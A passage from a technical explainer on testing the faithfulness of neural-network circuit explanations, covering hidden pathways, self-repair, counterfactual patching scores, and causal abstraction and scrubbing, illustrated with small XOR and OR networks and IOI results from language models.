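Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, an edit that adds a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the layer's result. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

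They construct an example with four input activations and three hidden units, where ReLU again turns negative numbers into 0:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "class A" if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. The natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), where the sum is 0.25 and comes from u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), where the sum is 0.5 and comes from u₂. The natural class-B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the sum is 0 for both. The unit u₃ is 0 for all four activations.

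A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Then u₁ and u₂ are both 0, but u₃ is 0.5, so the answer changes to A. The edit works through u₃, which the network never uses to recognise an A. Someone who looked only at the output would count this as support for an explanation of how the network normally recognises an A.

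Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activations back onto the region between the natural A activations. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the answer is no longer A. The same edit to the other B example changes the answer through u₁, which the network does use for A, but projection cancels that change too. Moving an edit closer to natural activations therefore does not reliably separate genuine effects from misleading ones.

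The argument for extreme edits is that if a circuit has a sharp boundary, the nodes outside it have no influence on the behaviour, so no value written into them can change the result. The experimenters compare such an edit to flipping a switch in an unrelated room. By this standard, the failures outside the XOR circuits show that the excluded nodes can affect the output.

An extreme edit can show that a component omitted from a circuit has some influence on the output, even if that influence is negligible at the values the component normally takes. Suppose the output is P + 0.01R and R normally lies between −1 and 1. R then moves the output at most 0.01 away from P, and a circuit without R is an excellent approximation. Setting R to 1,000 shifts the output by 10 and makes the circuit fail. In a densely connected network, nearly every node has some small weight on a route to the output, so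 a large enough edit may break every circuit except the full model.

Researchers also cannot simply discard extreme results, because they estimate the normal range from the inputs they tested, and a value outside that range may be normal for an input they didn't test. For example, the components that seem to become active when an IOI sentence mentions a kiss or a necklace might look always inactive to someone who tested only other sentences.

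### Looking for hidden pathways

Researchers cannot easily check whether hidden pathways mislead real experiments, because they do not know which edits succeed for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest signal it received on any benchmark prompt, so it stayed inactive unless an edit activated it. After each edit that produced the desired answer, they switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the edit had relied on a planted pathway.

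They first tried to identify these misleading edits by their distance from natural activations. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random misleading edit as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This may be because a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer.

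Looking at later parts of the network worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural. Comparing whole patterns of activation helped in only some of these cases.

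A check for heavy reliance on out-of-range neurons flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard edits in the unmodified models. This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons, because the check misses most of those that involve unnatural combinations. On the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of misleading successes of the first kind but at most 2.6% of the second.

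Edits found by optimisation need more caution. Liu and Chen trained an algorithm to find an edit that would change the pronoun, using models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range. Between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, they barred the search from the direction it would normally use and from the directions in which activations vary most. When they excluded one or four of these high-variance directions, about 30% of the successes on a subject–verb agreement task relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for misleading successes, because this model had no planted pathway to check against.

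Both papers stress that how serious the problem is depends on what the researcher claims. A hidden pathway matters if the claim is that the edited component produces the behaviour in ordinary runs, but not if the claim is only that the edit controls the output.

### Self-repair

Even an edit that uses a normal value can give a misleading result, because later components may compensate for it, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

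*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.6, later components have made up 0.4. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are the best-known example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main name movers together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A circuit without the backups would predict that ablating only the name movers causes a much larger loss than it does in the model, so it fails in the same way as {A} under do(A=0).

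Backups are hard to find because, as Gong and colleagues prove, a completely dormant one can look the same as an irrelevant component until something disables the main path. Their method measures the effect of ablating each candidate with and without the main heads present, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows when those heads are removed. In the OR network, B's effect grows from 0 to 0.5 when A is set to 0, because ablating B then changes the output on half of the inputs. An irrelevant node's effect would be 0 in both cases.

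On the IOI task, this method scored 0.941 at ranking the known backups above other heads; random guessing would score 0.5. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, which suggests that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method requires a researcher to identify the main heads first.

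Some compensation comes from parts that were already active. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two "negative heads", which lower the score of the correct name in ordinary runs. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower that score by less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They worked with four language models that judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. They model the contribution of a later component r as

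E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the contribution that remains when the signal is absent and γ_r is a fixed slope. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. The component contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 when an ablation removes the signal. It seems to switch on to repair the damage, but it follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope "counterweights".

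Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so the rule holds only within the normal range. On the IOI task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all as counterweights.

This is good evidence that some self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there, but weaker evidence that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical. Three of the IOI heads also did not fit the pattern.

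The two explanations have different consequences for a circuit. A counterweight affects the output in every ordinary run, so a circuit that omits it is missing part of the normal computation. A dormant backup contributes nothing until the main path fails. A circuit that omits it can correctly describe how the model produces the right name in an ordinary run, but lead to a badly wrong prediction of what happens when someone disables the name movers to remove the behaviour.

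## Counterfactual faithfulness: exchanging parts between two runs

A counterfactual test uses two runs, whereas a plain intervention writes a value into a single run. The researcher combines the circuit's values from one run with the environment's values from the other and checks which run the resulting output matches. A circuit is counterfactually faithful for a given pair of inputs if it correctly accounts for the results of these exchanges.

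If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the model should give the clean output when the circuit has its clean values and not when it has its corrupted ones, regardless of which run the values in the rest of the network come from.

### The same calculation, a different question

If A had taken its X = 0 value during the OR network's run on X = 1, the output would still have been 1, because B would still have been 1. This is the same calculation as do(A=0) on the input X = 1, one of the earlier interventional questions about this network. Every exchange between runs is also an intervention, and a researcher can compute its result exactly by rerunning the network.

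An interventional question is about how the network responds to an edit, and the researcher may choose any value, whereas a counterfactual question is about why two particular runs ended differently, so the values must come from those runs. In the counterfactual case, the researcher must also change all the circuit's nodes together, which rules out edits such as setting A to 50 and ignoring the rest. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, which reports this third round of the XOR experiments, notes that Pearl's "do" operates on a single run and that newer formalisms describe comparisons between runs directly.

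Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses "counterfactual" more broadly, for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the current input. This includes the values set by zero and mean ablation, which do not involve a specific second run.

### Four scores

The post treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its environment. Researchers can overwrite either part, in either run, which gives four experiments:

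| Score | Input to the model | Part overwritten | Source of the new values | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Circuit | Clean run | the clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | Circuit | Corrupted run | the clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Environment | Clean run | the clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Environment | Corrupted run | the clean output remains |

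Tests of sufficiency and completeness use denoising, while tests of necessity and independence use noising. A circuit fails the completeness test if clean activations from outside the circuit can restore the behaviour on their own.

In the OR network, with X = 1 as the clean run, the circuit {A} scores as follows:

- Sufficiency: on X = 0, set A to 1. B stays at 0, and 1 OR 0 is 1. The clean output returns, so the score is 1.
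- Necessity: on X = 1, set A to 0. B stays at 1, and 0 OR 1 is 1. The clean output has not disappeared, so the score is 0.
- Completeness: on X = 0, set B to 1. A stays at 0, and the output is 1. The environment has restored the behaviour, so the score is 0.
- Independence: on X = 1, set B to 0. A stays at 1, and the output is 1. The clean output remains, so the score is 1.

The same steps in the AND network give the opposite result on every score, because one active path is no longer enough:

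| Circuit and network | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} in the OR network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} in the AND network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} in either network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit {B} has the same scores as {A}. With {A, B}, the environment is empty, so overwriting the environment changes nothing, and overwriting the circuit turns one run into the other. By these scores, neither path alone is adequate in either network. We can also see why from the scores, since a single path is enough but not needed in the OR network, and needed but not enough in the AND network.

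These patterns depend on which run the researcher calls clean. Suppose X = 0 is clean, so the behaviour to explain is an output of 0. The OR network outputs 0 only when A and B are both 0, so it acts as an AND gate for this behaviour. Setting A to 0 on the input X = 1 leaves B at 1 and the output at 1, so {A} now fails on sufficiency. Its four scores become 0, 1, 1, 0, which was the AND pattern. In the AND network, either node alone can produce a 0, and the scores become 1, 0, 0, 1.

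Earlier work also uses the names of these scores differently. Arora and colleagues test completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, which corresponds to necessity here. Wang and colleagues' original completeness criterion compares the circuit and the model after removing the same nodes from both. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* objects that, under this criterion, a circuit with irrelevant nodes that harm its performance can count as incomplete until those nodes are removed.

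### Which nodes recompute

Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, while necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. If A and B cannot affect each other, as in the two gate networks, the two scores in each pair must agree. Scores in a pair can differ only because a patch holds the overwritten nodes fixed while the other nodes recompute from the inputs they now receive.

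Two variations on the gate networks show this. In the relay network, B copies A instead of X, and the output is A AND B. In the backup network, B is 1 only when X is 1 and A is 0, and the output is A OR B. In both, the output normally equals X, and the circuit is again {A}.

| Network | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

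In the relay network, setting A to 1 on the corrupted input turns B on, which restores the clean output. The independence test holds B at its corrupted value of 0, so A cannot turn it on and the output falls to 0. The sufficiency score includes all of the circuit's downstream effects, even those that pass through nodes outside it. A comment under *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* distinguishes these indirect effects, which researchers measure by restoring the circuit, from direct effects, which they measure by ablating everything else.

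In the backup network, setting A to 0 on the clean input activates B, so the output stays at 1. The completeness test instead holds B at its value from the clean run, where it was inactive, so the output stays at 0. Comparing these scores with those of the OR network distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, since {A} fails the necessity test in both networks. It also fails completeness if B was already producing the behaviour in the clean run, as in the OR network, but passes completeness if B responds only when A fails.

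Depth creates a further asymmetry between noising and denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron then responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean head and both clean words. Patching individual paths gives a similar contrast. Restoring the behaviour requires clean paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, while preserving it when everything else is corrupted also requires a clean path from the head to the neuron. Restoring the behaviour may therefore require patching only a cross-section of the circuit.

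### The XOR circuits, third round

Input-output tests had not distinguished circuit #34 from circuit #44, and edits to individual nodes had favoured #34 only slightly. The experimenters computed the four counterfactual scores on the four ideal XOR inputs. Several circuits had perfect sufficiency and several had perfect necessity, so neither score identified a single best circuit. Circuit #34 scored higher than every other circuit on both completeness and independence.

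*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* concludes that the causal effect of the environment was the main differentiator. This fairly describes which experiments worked, but the environment's values cannot be the whole reason. Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they differ in which part recomputes, and only independence separated the candidates.

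The network's layered structure could explain this. The output neuron receives values only from the second hidden layer, so if a circuit contains both neurons in that layer, overwriting the circuit fixes everything the output neuron receives. Whichever first-layer neurons it includes, such a circuit passes on sufficiency, and it also passes on necessity whenever the two runs have different answers. When the experimenter overwrites the environment instead, the second-layer neurons recompute their values, and corrupted values from any omitted first-layer neurons can reach them. Completeness and independence can therefore detect an omission that sufficiency and necessity miss.

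This also helps to explain why the difference was clearer in the new round than in the previous one. Writing ordinary values into nodes outside the circuit had little effect in the previous round, whereas replacing the entire environment changes all the omitted nodes at once. But the result still comes from one small network and four inputs, and different scores might do better on another network.

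Until then, the experimenters had represented each set of neurons by the version with the most edges. When they scored the best versions of #34 with different edges, all of them tied, even some where neither version contained the other. The post suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit here, and proposes examining the network's parameters next.

The tie may have a simpler explanation. If the patches overwrite whole neurons, as the description implies, two versions with the same neurons receive the same patches and must get the same scores. Path patching could test the edges separately by corrupting only the connections that a particular version omits. The tie shows that these four scores cannot distinguish between sets of edges, but it is not evidence that every activation-based test would fail to.

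### Causes that single patches miss

The OR network raises an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther set out the simple counterfactual account, on which one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window and both rocks hit it at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the window, so on this account neither rock caused it to break.

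Mueller argues that interpretability research inherits this mistake whenever it patches one component at a time and keeps those that change the output. The components need not form an exact logic gate. Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, feed a node whose value is the sigmoid of 6A₁ + 6A₂ − 3:

- With both neurons at 1, the node's value is 0.9999.
- With one at 1 and the other at 0, it is 0.953.
- With both at 0, it is 0.047.

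Switching off either neuron alone lowers the value by less than 0.05, so a search with a threshold of 0.1 would discard both, even though switching off both together lowers it by 0.95. Either neuron's signal is enough to bring the sigmoid close to its maximum, so adding the other's raises the value only slightly.

Accepting a few missed components keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search that misses redundant components will consistently leave out those kinds of information.

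Backup components are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a window that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Patching a single component misses the dormant backup, and it detects the main component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on self-repair by McGrath and colleagues in which backups compensate for about 70% of the original effect, leaving about 30% to detect.

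It is less certain how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backups and widespread redundancy, but had not yet found a group of components in a large language model in which each component had the same effect whether or not the others were active. Components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so each can still be detected.

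### Combining noising and denoising

Testing every combination of components would find redundant causes, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Mueller recommends a procedure that takes fewer tests, which is to ablate each component when it is active, inject a high activation when it is not, and keep the component if either change affects the output. For pairs of prompts, this means both noising and denoising. In the sigmoid example, turning on either neuron when both are off raises the value from 0.047 to 0.953, so denoising finds both neurons.

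Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), turn this into a way of classifying edges. They consider a node that receives several edges and distinguish three arrangements. In an AND gate, the node has its effect only if all the edges are active. In an OR gate, one active edge is enough. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately to a sum. Noising a single edge has an effect in AND and ADDER gates, and denoising a single edge has an effect in OR and ADDER gates. The researchers therefore run a circuit search in each direction and compare the results:

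- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The classification was checked in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same node and measuring the node's remaining effect on the output as a change in KL divergence.

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
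| One | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Part of this agreement follows from the definition, since an edge counts as OR only if noising it alone had too small an effect for it to be included. The result for removing both edges is more informative, because an irrelevant pair would have little effect together, whereas here removing the last edge lowers the effect from 0.27 to 0. These edges are good candidates for redundant causes in a language model, but the pattern does not show whether both carry the signal in an ordinary run or one becomes important only when the other fails.

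The distinction also explains why searches return different circuits. ACDC usually works by noising. In the OR network, if it corrupts A first, the output stays at 1, so it removes A permanently. Corrupting B then changes the output, so it keeps B. If it corrupted B first, it would keep only A. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others clean, so it finds neither A nor B.

Chen and colleagues combined the two directions in three search methods: ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns through optimisation which edges to keep. They then removed each circuit from the model and measured how well the rest could still do the IOI task. A lower accuracy means that less of the mechanism remained outside the circuit. With circuits of 1,000 edges, the accuracies were:

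| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement came from denoising, but denoising alone gave circuits that matched the model less well when run by themselves. The combined circuits matched it about as well as the noising circuits did. This fits the gate analysis, in which the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour must include every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. For the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour, AND and OR swap roles.

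The circuits found by the combined searches also varied less. Across 30 circuits found with different random seeds, again with 1,000 edges on IOI, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for Edge Pruning. Some of the earlier variation therefore seems to come from arbitrary choices among redundant edges. These reductions alone do not show how much variation remained.

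Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the known roles of the IOI heads and found that AND gates tended to join components with different functions. Induction heads, for instance, needed edges both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that copy information about the previous word. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. These patterns give some independent support for the classification, because the search did not use the heads' known roles.

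The method takes at most twice as much computation as an ordinary search, but its labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges will appear only in the larger one and be mislabeled as AND edges. The researchers therefore keep the two circuits about equal in size. The labels also depend on which prompt is treated as clean and which as corrupted. Swapping the two prompts also swaps the two searches, so every AND edge becomes an OR edge and vice versa.

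The rule can fail for other kinds of gate, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover XOR. Suppose two nodes both change from 0 to 1 between the runs and feed an XOR gate. Patching either node alone changes the output in both directions, so the rule classifies their edges as ADDER edges, although changing both nodes leaves the output unchanged. The rule also misses all three nodes that feed a gate requiring at least two of them to be active. Corrupting one node leaves two active, and restoring one leaves two inactive, so single patches have no effect in either direction.

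### When dependence does not pass along a chain

Following the arrows in a circuit diagram can mislead, because A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but would still have survived if the boulder had never rolled.

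To write the example as a small network, let A be 1 if the boulder rolls, let B copy A, and let the hiker survive if A is 0 or B is 1. When A is 1, setting B to 0 changes survival from 1 to 0. Setting A to 0 instead changes B to 0 as well, and survival stays at 1. A affects B and B affects survival, but A doesn't affect survival, because its direct effect and its effect through B cancel. In a network with many parallel routes, Mueller expects such failures to be common unless B is a bottleneck through which all of A's influence must pass.

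This matters for circuit searches that keep only components with a measurable effect on the final output. Earlier work on Pythia-70m found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges leading into that feature, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences.

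The case shows that a circuit can account for an output while omitting how the model computes an important intermediate step. But if we search for every such local dependence, the graph quickly becomes too large to understand. Mueller also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts used more than the general ability to continue a sequence. He recommends keeping some local dependencies, using more varied data to filter out incidental ones, and reading each edge as a claim only about the two nodes it joins.

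### What the corrupted input leaves out

All four scores concern the difference between a clean run and a corrupted one, so the choice of corrupted input determines what the circuit has to explain. Suppose the AND network has a second input, W, and B copies W instead of X. Both inputs are 1 in the clean run. If only X is changed to 0 in the corrupted run, B is 1 in both runs, and {A} scores 1 on all four tests. If both inputs are changed to 0, {A} scores 0, 1, 1, 0, as it did in the original AND network.

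Both results are correct. A alone explains why the output differs between the first two runs, because B has the same value in each, but A is not all the network needs to produce a 1. A researcher who reported the perfect scores without specifying the corrupted input could easily give the impression that it is.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how the same choice works for the IOI prompt "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary". Each corrupted version changes different information:

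| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is John, now the first name listed | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is John, still the second name listed | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
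| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name differs, and none appears twice | All the components that handle the names |

A circuit found with the second prompt could omit every component that tracks position and still pass all four tests. Its environment would have the correct position in both runs, so exchanging it would preserve that information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring what individual components do, and a wide range of corrupted prompts for confirming a circuit. The confirmation should vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle while replacing all components outside it.

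A wider change also has a disadvantage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, and that a clean value may be incompatible with a corrupted context. It recommends control patches to unrelated states and tests on prompts from other families, which can help distinguish a missing component from damage caused by the exchange itself.

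The XOR inputs (0,0) and (1,1) cannot test the circuit, because they differ in both positions but have the same answer, 0. Exchanging all of the network's values between the two runs would leave the answer unchanged, so no circuit, including the full model, could pass on necessity. The scores have their intended meaning only if the corrupted run differs from the original in behaviour as well as input.

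## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

Swapping a single intermediate value between runs on the XOR inputs (0,0) and (1,1) can be informative if the researcher has proposed what the value represents, even though these inputs cannot test a circuit as a whole. Suppose one node computes x OR y, another computes x AND y, and the output is 1 when the first node is 1 and the second is 0. Copying the first node's value from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,0) should then change the output to 1, although both runs normally output 0.

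These tests check the claim about how a behaviour happens, whereas most of the earlier ones checked which part of the network produces it. They also reverse the usual order of work, because the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm before looking for the activations that carry it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this strategy "what-then-where".

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

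The candidate algorithm is itself a small causal graph, with variables such as "x OR y" where the network has activations. Comparing the two takes a pair of translations. One, τ, converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, converts an edit to a variable into an edit to the network. (In the section on interventional faithfulness, τ translated edits; here it translates states.) The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every edit i under consideration,

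τ(network's state on x after ω(i)) = algorithm's state on x after i.

An algorithm is faithful to a network if editing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as making the corresponding edit in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability because it gives a precise sense in which a simple algorithm can be faithful to an opaque network.

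The strong form of the definition allows any edit to the algorithm. In practice, researchers allow only values that some input actually produces, a version that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call "input-restricted". The usual test is the interchange intervention, which takes two inputs, a base b and a source s:

1. Run the algorithm on s and record the value of one variable, v. Run the network on s and record the activations that supposedly represent v.
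2. Run the algorithm on b, but give v its value from s.
3. Run the network on b, but give those activations their values from s.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs (b, s) on which the outputs agree. An IIA of 1 for every variable means that the algorithm correctly predicted the network's output for every exchange tested.

### Two algorithms for XOR

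Two algorithms that always give the same answer can still differ under an exchange. Both of these compute XOR:

- Algorithm 1 computes U = x OR y and V = x AND y, then outputs U AND NOT V.
- Algorithm 2 computes P = x AND NOT y and Q = NOT x AND y, then outputs P OR Q.

Suppose a network computes XOR correctly, and two researchers disagree about whether its hidden node H represents U or P. Input-output tests cannot show who is right, because the two algorithms agree on all four inputs. An exchange with (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source can distinguish the two hypotheses.

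| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First variable on the base | U = 1 | P = 0 |
| Second variable on the base | V = 1 | Q = 0 |
| First variable on the source | U = 1 | P = 1 |
| Output after exchanging the first variable | 1 AND NOT 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

Researchers can copy H's activation from the run on (1,0) into the run on (1,1). If the network then outputs 1, H does not represent U as Algorithm 1 uses it. If it outputs 0, H does not represent P as Algorithm 2 uses it. Either result refutes one reading of H but not the algorithm itself, since P, for example, might be in a different node. In a larger network, self-repair could also keep the output at 0.

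IIA extends the test to all 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The table gives the score for each interpretation of H, for each possible case of what H actually does.

| What H does | IIA if read as U | IIA if read as P |
|---|---|---|
| Represents U in a network that runs Algorithm 1 | 16/16 | 10/16 |
| Represents P in a network that runs Algorithm 2 | 10/16 | 16/16 |
| Has no effect on the output | 11/16 | 11/16 |

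In the last row, a node that does nothing still gets 0.69 under either reading, because many exchanges are not supposed to change the output. An IIA of 0.7 is therefore little evidence of even partial success here.

The method also depends on researchers proposing the right algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real causal structure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* adds that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

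### Variables that span several neurons

A network may not store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose two neurons hold (U + V)/√2 and (U − V)/√2. Exchanging either neuron changes both variables, so neither neuron matches U or V. But their sum divided by √2 is U, and their difference divided by √2 is V. A researcher can therefore edit U without changing V by switching to these coordinates, exchanging the first, and switching back.

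Sutter and colleagues call such a change of coordinates an alignment map. It must be reversible, so that each edited state corresponds to exactly one set of activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets, and gradient descent adjusts the map until exchanging those coordinates makes the network give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs held back from training.

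The original version of DAS is limited to linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, which reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along particular directions in activation space.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a different test for a proposed algorithm. A hypothesis again consists of a graph of the network, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. But the researcher does not have to predict how the output will change. If the hypothesis is right, many activations could be swapped for others without harming the model's performance, and causal scrubbing makes all of those swaps at once. It works backwards from the output:

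1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Consider each node that feeds the output. If the hypothesis says that the node represents some variable, pick a random input on which that variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Compute the node's activation from the new input, which now serves as the reference for the nodes further back, and repeat the procedure there.
4. If the hypothesis says that a node doesn't matter, use its activation on a random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed the same later node share one random input.
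5. Calculate the output from these mixed activations. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the untouched model.

Suppose a network runs Algorithm 1, with U in one node and V in another, and the reference input is (1,1). Under the correct hypothesis, the first node may take its activation from (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), since U is 1 on all three, but the second must take its activation from (1,1), the only input on which V is 1. The output is 0 in every case, which is the correct output for (1,1).

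Now suppose the hypothesis is that the two nodes hold P and Q. Both variables are 0 on (1,1), so the first node may take its activation from (0,0), (0,1) or (1,1), and the second from (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1). The first node is then 1 two-thirds of the time and the second is 0 two-thirds of the time, so the output is wrong with probability 4/9. Averaged over the four reference inputs, accuracy falls from 100% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

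Causal scrubbing tests the rest of the network more strictly than IIA does. An interchange intervention on U leaves V's node alone, so U gets a perfect IIA even if the researcher doesn't know where V is. If a scrubbing hypothesis includes only U's node, scrubbing treats V's node as unimportant and fills it with random values, which lowers accuracy to 69%. Scrubbing likewise rejects the path through A as a full explanation of the OR network, because randomising B makes the output wrong on half of the runs with X = 0.

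IIA tests a variable's values more strictly than causal scrubbing, which, as Redwood Research acknowledges, checks only which inputs share a value. Causal scrubbing therefore cannot distinguish a variable from its negation. Suppose an interpretation had a node for the network's answer but computed the opposite of XOR there. It would group the inputs as XOR does, so scrubbing would not lower its score. Its IIA would be 0 because it would predict the wrong output for every exchange.

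A vague hypothesis also has an advantage under causal scrubbing, because it permits fewer swaps. Redwood Research's results on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance show this. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The second and third claims specified how the heads obtain this information.

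| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

On this scale, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. A single run testing the full hypothesis could combine activations from up to 51 inputs, so many small errors could add up. A detailed hypothesis that scores 72% may therefore reflect more understanding than a vaguer one that scores 88%, which makes the percentages hard to compare across hypotheses.

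The standard account of induction heads, which many researchers had accepted, also did poorly on the test. In a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of performance on text where copying is likely to help. In that account, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head matches those marks against the current token. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens and adding other routes for information. One of the researchers later wrote in a comment on the post that the negative results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

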